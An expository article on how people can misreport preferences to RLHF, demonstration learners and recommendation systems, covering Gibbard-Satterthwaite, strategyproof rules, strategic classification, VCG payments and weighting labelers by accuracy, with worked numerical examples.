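The people in these studies were mostly trying to improve their own recommendations. One listener can get more punk without changing what anyone else hears. Many also wanted the service to understand them correctly. Research on strategic classification often considers a different motive, such as a loan applicant wanting approval whether or not they deserve it. In the earlier shared-room example, the person who reported 10 gained at the expense of people who wanted the room darker. Neither study measured how many users would try to gain at other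 people's expense.

It is hard to predict from behaviour on personal feeds whether people would steer a system that learns from many users, because on a personal feed each person's clicks have a large effect and no opponents exaggerate in reply. People may also be wrong about what works. Cen and colleagues told participants what information the algorithm used, but users of real platforms have to guess. The experiment also did not test whether steering led to better recommendations.

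Some people try to influence what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds.

Experiments on AI training come closer to a shared outcome. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from its training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according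 to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a follow-up session. Participants could have earned the most by accepting unfair offers, both to keep the money and to teach the AI to accept such offers later. They rejected unfair offers instead, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as relying more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

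This motive differs from the one in the models of strategic demonstrators and labelers, where people misreport to get a result that suits them. People may also teach a shared system what they think is right, even when doing so leaves them worse off. If they disagree about what is right, they could still teach it conflicting behaviour. None of these experiments asked people to compare a chatbot's answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to RLHF.

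In the 2024 experiments, training an AI also changed people's later behaviour. When participants returned for another session, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept behaving as if they still were. A designer who switches off the learning to observe people's ordinary preferences may therefore record habits they formed while it was on.

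## Can any rule make honesty each person's best choice?

The people in these studies changed their behaviour because they expected a system to learn from it. A strategyproof rule, under which no one can gain by lying, would remove the selfish reason to do this. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that almost no voting rules are strategyproof if people may have any preferences. Researchers have since extended these results to learning from demonstrations and RLHF, and have found exceptions by restricting what people can want and what the system can choose.

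### Three theorems about voting

When the answer with the most votes wins, a person's best vote can depend on how other people vote. Suppose nine people vote on three answers. Four vote for A and four for B. The ninth likes C best, B second and A least. Voting for C would leave A and B tied, so the ninth person does better to vote for B, which makes B win. If the other eight had split evenly between A and C, the same person should have voted for C.

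Gibbard proved in 1973 that under every deterministic procedure with three or more possible outcomes, someone's best action sometimes depends on what others do, unless one person dictates the outcome. The actions can be grades or bids as well as votes. Satterthwaite independently proved the version for ranked ballots in 1975. If three or more options can win, either one voter dictates the winner or some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

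A dictatorial rule always gives one fixed person their favourite outcome. That person has no reason to lie, and nobody else's report affects the result. The other exception is a "duple" rule, which can produce only two outcomes. If the operator of the shared room offers only 3 and 7 and lets the majority decide, nobody can ever gain by voting for the one they like less.

In 1978 Gibbard extended his result to rules that use chance, proving that any such rule that is strategyproof must be equivalent to a fixed lottery over duple rules and unilateral rules. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's input counts, and that person picks from a fixed menu, which may include gambles. Dictatorship is the case where the menu contains every outcome. The operator could therefore pick one person at random and let them set the brightness, which voting theorists call a random dictatorship.

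In the shared-room example, choosing the middle report is also strategyproof, although this rule is neither dictatorial nor duple. The theorems don't apply because everyone in that example prefers brightness levels closer to their ideal. Gibbard and Satterthwaite also allowed for people who like levels 2 and 7 but hate 4.

### From ballots to demonstrations

Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies even when a system learns from behaviour, such as a walk across the park, instead of ballots. It is hard to say what would make a walk dishonest, but the theorem concerns only whether each person has a course of action that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard called a procedure straightforward if everyone always has such a course of action.

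Fickinger and colleagues treat a robot that learns from several people as a procedure that turns their demonstrations into a plan. Voting is the special case in which nobody has to move around and each person just picks an action. A deterministic robot can be straightforward, meaning that each person has a best demonstration whatever the others do, only if it chooses between two possible paths or lets one person choose the path. A robot that uses chance must follow a lottery over rules of these two kinds, called duple and unilateral. The result for robots that use chance assumes that each person's best demonstration stays best when their preferences change slightly.

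Both results assume that people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what the robot does afterwards. Neither shows how often someone can gain by misleading the robot or how much harm that does. A rule that one person could manipulate in only one of a million cases would still fail Gibbard's test, as a plain average does.

### How one labeler can mislead RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues show how much harm is possible in RLHF. Their simplest example has two labelers and two features, which could be how brief and how cautious an answer is. Labeler 1 cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about caution, with weights (0, 1). The system must choose between answer $a$, with features (1/2, 1/2), and answer $b$, with features (3/4, 0).

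If both labelers are honest, a learner that adds up their utilities gives $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of 3/4, so it chooses $a$. Labeler 1 would prefer $b$. If labeler 1 labels as though their weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike caution, the learner calculates:

| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, as reported | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, as reported | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reported total | 1/2 | 3/4 |
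| True total | 1 | 3/4 |

Now $b$ wins. Labeler 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4. Labeler 2 can retaliate by reporting (−1, 1), which brings both reported totals to 0.

Maximising the utility of the worst-off labeler doesn't prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues give labeler 2 weights of (1/2, 1/2) and keep everything else the same. Honest reports again lead to $a$, which is worth 1/2 to both labelers. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), $a$ appears to be worth nothing to them, so a system that must pick one of the two answers switches to $b$, which leaves labeler 2 worst-off with a utility of 3/8.

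A labeler can do far more damage through a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten labelers judge answers on accuracy, humour and the number of bullet points. Nine of them put a weight of 1 on accuracy and the tenth puts a weight of 1 on humour. Answer A scores 9 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for humour and 10 for bullet points. If everyone labels honestly, A's total is 81 and B's is 0.1.

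The tenth labeler then acts as if only bullet points mattered. If the learner accepts weights of up to 9, B's reported total becomes $9 \times 10 = 90$ and B wins. True welfare drops from 81 to 0.1, while the tenth labeler gains just 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that the Pessimistic Social Welfare method would otherwise achieve. The method estimates each labeler's weights and maximises their sum, with an allowance for estimation error.

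The loss is so large partly because the nine honest labelers have weak preferences, each using only a ninth of the range that the learner allows. If they all had weights of 9, answer A would total 729 and no single labeler could overturn it. Lowering the maximum weight would also protect them, but it would treat strong preferences as mild. Dropping the bullet-point feature would work too, but the designer would have to know that nobody cared about it.

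### At most one part in *k*

A designer might accept some loss of welfare in return for a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most $1/k$ of the greatest possible welfare in the worst case. This limit is half with two labelers and 0.1% with a thousand, and collecting more labels from each person doesn't raise it.

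The proof turns an RLHF method into a voting rule. It gives every option its own feature, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking of the options. Each labeler gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, just under 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. If the RLHF method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that a deterministic method must be dictatorial (one labeler determines the outcome) or duple (at most two options can ever win).

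Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator, and everyone else likes labeler 1's second choice best and labeler 1's favourite least. The method picks labeler 1's favourite, which has a total value of 1, although the second choice has a total value of almost $k$ because everybody likes it. A duple method can do even worse, since all the labelers may agree on an option that is not one of its two possible outcomes.

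Drawing the dictator at random doesn't help if each labeler has a favourite that nobody else wants and they all share the same second choice. Whichever labeler is drawn, the result is worth about 1, while the shared second choice is worth about $k$. Adding duple rules to the lottery makes little difference when many options could have been the shared one, because each duple rule covers only two options.

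This part of the proof, which covers rules that use chance, has a gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat every rule in the lottery as dictatorial or duple, whereas Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows any unilateral rule. For example, a system could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between that labeler's top two options. No labeler gains by lying, and in the example above the system picks the shared second choice half the time, for a total of about $k/2$. Giving each labeler two private favourites ahead of the shared option brings this rule back down to about 1, so the bound may well be right even though the published argument is incomplete.

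The proof also relies on extreme examples. Labelers with a thousand private favourites and one excellent compromise are probably rare, and the bound doesn't predict how much a strategyproof method would lose with ordinary disagreements. Kleine Buening and colleagues respond to the bound by relaxing strategyproofness. They use a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which leaves labelers only a small possible gain from misreporting.

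### A separate vote on every question

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep exact strategyproofness by changing the kind of outcome that people choose. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. But their system decides a stream of two-answer questions, each of which it can settle differently, rather than picking one option from many.

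For a question $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. A model with weights $\theta$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve from earlier. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise everything the model does with one vector, which they call its impact:

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right].$$

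The model's impact, $\psi(\theta)$, is how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin toss would. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$ compared with coin tosses. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's weights, but it is just a weighted sum of the components of its impact. The possible impacts also form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a standard problem in linear optimisation.

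The paper then defines a family of rules called voting by issues. On each question, every person counts as voting for the answer that their reported weights favour, however slightly. The votes determine how often the model gives each answer. A rule only has to ensure that an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely, and that the model always gives an answer everyone votes for. Majority rule and answering in proportion to the votes both meet these requirements.

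These rules are strategyproof because a person's utility is a sum over questions, and a false vote on any question can only raise the chance of the answer they like less. An honest report therefore casts the right vote on every question. Each question is in effect a duple rule, which chooses between two fixed outcomes and which Gibbard's theorem permits. Combining many such rules remains strategyproof here because nobody's preference on one question depends on how the system answers another. People who agree to trade votes across questions may still gain.

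Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproofness in terms of menus. Other people's reports determine a person's menu, which is the set of results that person can get by varying their own report. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest report always gets them their favourite result on the menu. In the two-labeler example, labeler 1 could get either $a$ or $b$ from the learner that adds up utilities, but honesty got them $a$, which they liked less.

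A random dictatorship over whole models has the same average effect as drawing a new person for every question, which is the same as answering in proportion to the votes. The developer doesn't need to train a model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the lottery's average effect, exactly or as closely as desired, by giving each possible answer with a suitable probability. The developer has to fix each person's chance of selection before seeing any reports.

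### Is RLHF strategyproof after all?

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that even standard RLHF, with its pooled labels, can be strategyproof. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. The explanation begins with the condition that the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\,\alpha_z\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mu_z\,\alpha_z\right].$$

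Here $\mu_z$ is the share of labels for the first answer to question $z$. The condition resembles the one for pooled demonstrations, where the fitted walker had to match the paths' average feature counts. Now the model's average effect must match the average effect of drawing a labeler at random for each question and giving the answer that labeler chose.

If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, $\mu_z$ is the share of labelers who prefer it. Pooled RLHF is then a form of voting by issues, so it is strategyproof. If every labeler also has the same chance of labeling each question, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship.

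But if labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the label shares also reflect how strong people's preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler can then always do better by scaling up their reported weights, and that no finite exaggeration is the best one. Kleine Buening and colleagues study learners that estimate the size of each labeler's weights, which makes exaggeration more powerful still. Their two-labeler example shows the difference when the only question is whether to give answer $a$ or $b$:

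| Learner | Labeler 1's report | Chance of $b$ | Labeler 1's utility | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up estimated utilities | Honest | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | (1, −1) | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pools noisy labels | Honest | 47% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| | (1, −1) | 53% | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Pools deterministic labels | Honest | 50% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| | (1, −1) | 50% | 0.63 | 0.88 |

With noisy labels, the false report makes labeler 1's preference for $b$ look more certain, so the model gives $b$ a little more often. The report has no effect with deterministic labels, because labeler 1 votes for $b$ either way. Exaggeration is weaker when the learner pools labels because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. On a single question with $N$ equally active labelers, no labeler can change the probability of an answer by more than $1/N$.

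The two papers also define an honest label differently. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeler with a mild preference who always picks their favourite is exaggerating, but with deterministic labels an honest labeler does exactly that. "Always pick your favourite" is also the more natural instruction to give a labeler, although people don't follow it perfectly. In a dataset on kidney allocation that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, participants changed their answer on 6.9% of the questions they saw more than once.

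### When the conditions fail

The result for pooled RLHF assumes that training and deployment use the same mix of questions. Suppose a labeler mildly dislikes long answers, with a weight of −1, but values careful ones, with a weight of 2. In training, every comparison is between a long, careful answer and a short, careless one, and the two differ by one unit on each feature. An honest label favours the long answer, by $2 - 1 = 1$. A model trained on such labels may learn to favour length as well as care. If users then ask questions where the answers differ only in length, the model picks the longer ones, and the labeler would have done better by choosing the short, careless answers in training.

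Training and deployment are unlikely to match exactly. Labelers often compare answers from an earlier version of a model, and the training that follows changes which answers it gives. An and Du similarly note that deploying a system that faces strategic users changes the inputs and feedback it gets later. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the mix of questions in advance. They add that their guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed while the developer trains a final layer on top of them, and become approximate if training also changes the model's internal representation.

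The model must also answer in proportion to the labels, so that a 60–40 split produces roughly a 60–40 mix of answers. A developer who wants the best answer every time will often prefer a model that always gives the highest-scoring one. That amounts to a majority vote when there are only two possible answers, but Gibbard's theorem applies again when there are three or more.

In that case the rule approximates the Borda count from earlier, based on how often each answer beats a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is missing from the data, such as who gave it. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. If $r(y)$ is the fitted score of answer $y$,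 then at the best fit

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\right] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

A labeler can exploit this by pretending that a strong rival to their favorite is worse than answers they consider bad. Suppose three labelers compare four answers in every possible pair. Two rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Answer A wins 8 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7. If the third labeler instead marks A as worse than both C and D, A wins only 6 and B comes first. The lie helps the third labeler even though all the labels are deterministic, because the system gives only the top answer.

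Some ways of combining labels would resist this lie. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before training, which leads to the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Answer A still beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the third labeler gains nothing. An and Du recommend rules of this general type as harder to manipulate than Borda, but Gibbard's theorem means that they can't be strategyproof for every set of preferences. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three people rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a single false vote can decide how the system breaks the tie.

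Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose estimating a distribution of possible scores for each answer rather than a single number. In their experiments, this revealed hidden context in the data and made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. A designer could use these distributions to find where labelers disagree, but would still need a rule for deciding between them.

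### What strategyproofness costs

A rule that counts votes but ignores how strongly people feel can do badly when a few people care much more than everyone else. Suppose one person would gain 1,000 from answer A, while 99 others would each gain 1 from answer B. Answer A is better by 901 in total, but majority rule picks B, and a random dictatorship picks B 99% of the time. The system can't just trust the first person's claim to gain 1,000, because any of the others could claim the same.

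Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of welfare lost under a random dictatorship can come arbitrarily close to 100%. In their example, strong preferences on one matter cancel out across the population, leaving only a slight preference that everyone shares. A random dictatorship follows the strong preferences and ignores the shared one. Nearly all the achievable welfare is lost, but that amount is small compared with what individuals could gain or lose.

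The authors also estimated the loss from real choices, using four datasets in which people decided who should get a kidney, compared chatbot answers, chose recipients for donated food, or judged whom a self-driving car should spare. They fitted weights to each person's choices, then compared the total under a random dictatorship, where everyone has an equal chance of being the dictator, to the best possible total.

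| Dataset | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost | Held-out choices the weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donation (412 Food Rescue) | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Self-driving car dilemmas (Moral Machine) | about 70% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. Wojtowicz and colleagues call it limited, which is fair compared with their worst case, but a quarter of the benefit of a chatbot's answers is a lot to lose. The same loss would apply to pooled RLHF with deterministic labels if everyone labeled each question equally often. The figure for the car dilemmas is the least reliable because the fitted weights predict people's other choices only a little better than chance, and errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are.

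Another strategyproof rule, such as majority rule, might lose less than a random dictatorship. If 80 of 100 people prefer an answer and everyone cares equally, majority rule gives that answer every time. A random dictatorship gives it 80% of the time, which achieves only 60% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a family of rules including both is strategyproof, but they measured only the random dictatorship on the four datasets.

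They also measured the losses against a total that assumes honest reports, which a learner that adds up utilities would reach only if nobody exploited it. In the two-labeler example, that learner achieves 1 when both labelers are honest but 0.75 when labeler 1 lies, while the strategyproof rule achieves 0.875 in both cases. Which approach would do better on real data depends on how many people would exaggerate and by how much, which none of the four datasets can show.

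## When does misreporting cost more than it gains?

Strategyproof rules remove the benefit of lying. Another way to keep people honest is to attach a disadvantage to lying. Someone who pretends to love grass has to walk through it, and someone who pretends to enjoy a film may have to sit through it. If the disadvantage outweighs anything the lie could gain, people have a reason to be honest even under a rule they could otherwise manipulate. The disadvantage may come from the behaviour itself, or a designer can add one by charging people for influence or by giving less influence to people whose reports prove wrong.

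### Paying to pass a test

Research on strategic classification studies people who spend money or effort to look better to an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with unread books.

In the model, a designer first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person can then change their features at a cost. The designer wants the decision to fit the person's original features, while the person wants to be accepted without too high a cost.

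Suppose a school scores applicants from 0 to 1 and wants to admit those with a true score above 0.5. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. If the school publishes a threshold of 0.5, everyone with a true score above 0.3 gets in. If it publishes a threshold of 0.7, only applicants with a true score above 0.5 get in, which is exactly the group the school wanted.

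The qualified applicants pay for this accuracy. Someone with a true score of 0.55 spends 0.75 to get a place they deserved anyway. If scores are evenly spread, a fifth of all applicants spend an average of 0.5 each. Total spending would be the same with a threshold of 0.5, but it would come from unqualified applicants with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

The correction also works badly when some people face higher costs. A family that pays 10 per unit can afford to raise their child's score by only 0.1, so the child, whose true score is 0.55, is left out. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies that found that making a classifier more accurate against gaming can lead to greater burdens on people and less fair treatment.

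Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold is as good as any other classifier when changing features costs only the difference in price between the old ones and the new ones, as with buying books. A designer can then learn a nearly optimal threshold from examples. For general costs, getting very close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Spammers can get past a filter by removing a link to malware, but the message is then of little use to them. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were only roughly right.

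### From admissions to shared preferences

A designer of a preference learner can also try to predict how people will respond and allow for it, but the school's method depends on conditions that a preference learner lacks. An applicant changes the input to a finished classifier, whereas a labeler changes the data from which the system learns. The school also makes a separate decision about each applicant, and one family's books don't affect another child's chances. People who share a room all get the same brightness, so each person's best report depends on what the others report.

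The school knows that every applicant will try to raise their score. In the shared room, some people exaggerate upwards and others downwards, and an operator who sees a 10 doesn't know how much to subtract. The school can also use past pupils' results to learn whom it should have admitted, whereas an operator trying to learn people's preferences may have nothing to check their reports against.

Research on performative prediction covers the broader set of cases where using a model changes the data its designer collects next. One approach is to keep retraining the model until it fits the data that results from its use, but in a shared system this can make exaggeration permanent. The two strategic walkers in the lawn example have no reason to change, so a robot that retrains on their walks will keep predicting the average perfectly without learning what either of them wants.

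### Demonstrations with consequences

Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. They call a preference-learning procedure "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their reward from their own actions. Person $i$ then chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})).$$

Here $R_i$ is how much person $i$ values a path, and $g$ turns everyone's demonstrations into the robot's path. The number $\beta$ is how much the demonstration itself matters relative to what the robot does afterwards.

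The shared room can illustrate the effect. Suppose each person first spends a day in a private room at a brightness they choose, and the operator then sets the shared room to the average of those choices. The person who wants 7 can still choose 10, but has to live with it for a day. If losses are squared distances in both rooms and the others are honest, the best choice exceeds the person's ideal by

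$$\frac{N \times \text{gap}}{1+\beta N^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and the gap is the distance from the honest average to the person's ideal. With $\beta = 0$ this is the earlier result, an overshoot of $N$ times the gap. The table shows the choice of someone who wants 7 when the honest average is 4 and the scale ends at 10.

| Weight on the private day (β) | Choice in a group of 3 | Choice in a group of 300 |
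|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.01 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.001 |

In a large group, a small loss is enough to discourage misreporting, because one person can hardly move the average. But some exaggeration always remains, because people lose almost nothing by changing the private room very slightly.

Exaggeration can stop completely when rewards come in steps. Fickinger and colleagues first assume that all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. They state that if $\beta > M$, each person has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do, under any procedure the robot uses. A dishonest demonstration loses the person at least 1 in reward, this loss is multiplied by $\beta$, and the robot can make up at most $M$ of it. For other rewards, they define $\gamma$ as the smallest difference between anyone's highest reward and their next highest, and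 the condition becomes $\beta > M/\gamma$. If rewards go up to 10 in steps of 0.1, $\beta$ has to exceed 100.

Fickinger and colleagues give no proofs, and their conditions are too weak for demonstrations that take many steps. They define $M$ as the largest reward for a single step, but a robot that takes 40 steps can earn up to $40M$. The argument works if $M$ is instead the largest total reward for a path and $\gamma$ is the smallest loss from choosing a path other than the best. Someone with two equally good demonstrations can still choose between them strategically, however large $\beta$ is.

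Smaller values of $\beta$ also discourage misreporting. Suppose three colleagues each choose one of three dishes at a trial lunch, and the canteen then serves the most popular dish at a later meal, drawing lots if there is a tie. One colleague values the dishes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two choose that person's second and third favourites. If the first colleague chooses honestly, the three-way tie gives the later meal an expected value of 0.33. Choosing the second favourite instead makes it win, which is worth 0.4. Lying is therefore better if the trial lunch doesn't matter, but if it matters as much as the later meal, honesty is better, with a total value of $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ compared with $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ for lying.

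Fickinger and colleagues consider all the ways of dividing a total value of 1 among three options. With $\beta = 0$, a person's best choice can depend on the others' choices in 1/3 of cases. With $\beta = 1$, the share falls to 1/9. (Their earlier paper gives this 1/9 as the share of cases that demonstrating protects, but the correct share is 2/9.) The same geometry gives a share of $1/(3+6\beta)$ for any $\beta$, which is about 1.6% when $\beta = 10$. The share never reaches zero, because people who like two options almost equally always lose little by lying.

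### When a click costs nothing

Ordinary online feedback is a hard case for this approach. If a false "like" takes no more effort than an honest one, the direct cost of lying is zero, however large $\beta$ is.

Even when lying has a downside, the system's later behaviour usually matters much more than one demonstration. If a canteen serves the winning dish 1,000 times after a single trial lunch, $\beta$ is 0.001 and the manipulable share is still about 33%. In the table above, people with the same $\beta$ still choose 10 even in a group of 300.

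People lose more by lying when they have to give more demonstrations. In the earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues, a robot watches each person choose $T$ times, takes the option they chose most often as their vote, and then acts once. To change their vote, a person has to pick something other than their favourite at least half the time. If options are worth at most 1 and the favourite is worth at least 0.1 more than any other, the person loses at least $0.1 \times T/2$ by lying and gains at most 1, so honesty is best once $T$ exceeds 20. If the robot acts 1,000 times, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20,000 demonstrations per person.

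These are worst-case figures, and most lies would gain far less than the maximum. Still, they give a designer a reason to rely more on behaviour that takes time, effort or money than on feedback that takes none. For example, watching a two-hour film to mislead a service takes two hours, although a person could avoid this by leaving the film playing unattended.

Behaviour that has real consequences for people can also mislead the system about their preferences. The objective uses the same $R_i$ for what people do themselves and what they want the robot to do, but someone who enjoys driving fast may want buses to drive slowly. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous tweets, because racist remarks would have had consequences for the people who made them. That would probably have deterred many pranksters, but people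 also hide harmless opinions from their employers, so the chatbot would have learned what is safe to say at work.

Even honest demonstrations may leave out the information needed for a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues describe two people who value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose letting people operate the robot in turn, and carrying out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. People who want their rewards early will take their favourite first, then their second favourite, and so on. The robot gives 1 point to a first choice, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third. About half the time it then chooses an action at random, and otherwise it chooses with probability proportional to the points. The second method amounts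 to picking a person at random and then one of their choices, with higher choices more likely, so nobody gains by changing the order. They state that the best possible welfare exceeds what this method achieves by a factor of at most a constant times $\sqrt{M \log M}$, where $M$ is now the number of possible actions.

### Charging for influence

A designer can also make misreporting costly by charging money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each person then pays the amount by which their participation reduces the total reported value for everyone else.

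In the earlier two-labeler example, answer $a$ is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while answer $b$ is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. If both are honest, the system chooses $a$. Labeler 1 pays nothing, because labeler 2 would get $a$ even without labeler 1. Labeler 2 pays 1/4, the amount labeler 1 loses by getting $a$ instead of $b$. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution, $b$ wins, but labeler 1 must pay the 1/2 that labeler 2 loses. That leaves labeler 1 with 1/4, compared with 1/2 for being honest.

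The payment makes each person's utility rise and fall with the group's total, so each person does best when the system finds the highest true total. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when people may have any preferences, whereas here everyone prefers to pay less.

VCG normally requires people to state what each outcome is worth to them. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) replace these statements with comparisons. Their example is a grid operator that needs households to shift their heating and cooling. Most people don't know how much money would make up for a slightly colder living room, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer.

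The operator asks each household to compare $K$ pairs of schedules, chosen to be as informative as possible. It fits cost weights to each household's answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, then uses the estimated costs to choose a schedule and calculate payments. In this version, the households receive money because they provide the service. To calculate each household's payment, the operator must compare the other households' costs with what they would be if that household took no part. The formula as printed instead lets the operator give that household work at no cost, so the operator never pays anyone.

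Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any misreporting is at most an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the error. In a version that alternates between asking questions and setting schedules over $T$ rounds, the average gain per round shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

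In the simulations, each household answered 1,000 questions, and true cost weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. When the operator simply paid households their estimated costs, a household gained up to 0.19 by overstating its weights by 0.1, and up to 0.22 by overstating them by 0.2. Under VCG, it gained at most 0.03 from the smaller overstatement and 0.01 from the larger. The simulations tested only lies that shift the weights by a fixed amount, although the theorem covers any false answers.

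The guarantee depends on three assumptions: people value money and the outcome in the same units, their costs are weighted sums of known features, and the operator knows how consistently each person answers. An operator who didn't know this consistency could mistake it for strong preferences.

Payments are the hardest of the three to justify for a shared chatbot. Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people have unequal wealth. A rich person's mild preference would outweigh a poor person's strong one. An outsider could pay to do harm, and someone with several accounts can sometimes avoid the intended payments. Payments in and out may not balance either. In the labeler example, the 1/4 that labeler 2 pays has to leave the group, because refunding people's payments would restore the incentive to lie. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that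 the operator of the electricity market may lose money.

### Earning influence by being right

Influence itself can replace money as the reward. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a system that gives labelers more weight when their reports prove accurate. In each round, labelers state how likely it is that the first of two answers is better. The system trains on the weighted average of their reports, releases the model, and learns from customers which answer they actually prefer. It then multiplies each labeler's weight by

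$$1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (\hat p - X)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the reported probability, $X$ is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ controls how fast weights change.

Squared error rewards honesty because a labeler who believes the probability is $p$ expects an error of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - X)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (\hat p - p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $\hat p = p$. Someone who believes 60% expects an error of 0.24 from saying so, and 0.40 from claiming to be certain.

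Small changes to the weight formula can make misreporting worthwhile. The popular Hedge method multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{error}}$. After one comparison with $\eta = 1$, a labeler who is 60% confident in an answer maximizes their expected weight by reporting about 68%. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that Hedge is not truthful. They prove the same for methods that estimate both the right answers and the labelers' reliability from the reports alone, because a labeler can then gain weight by agreeing with the majority.

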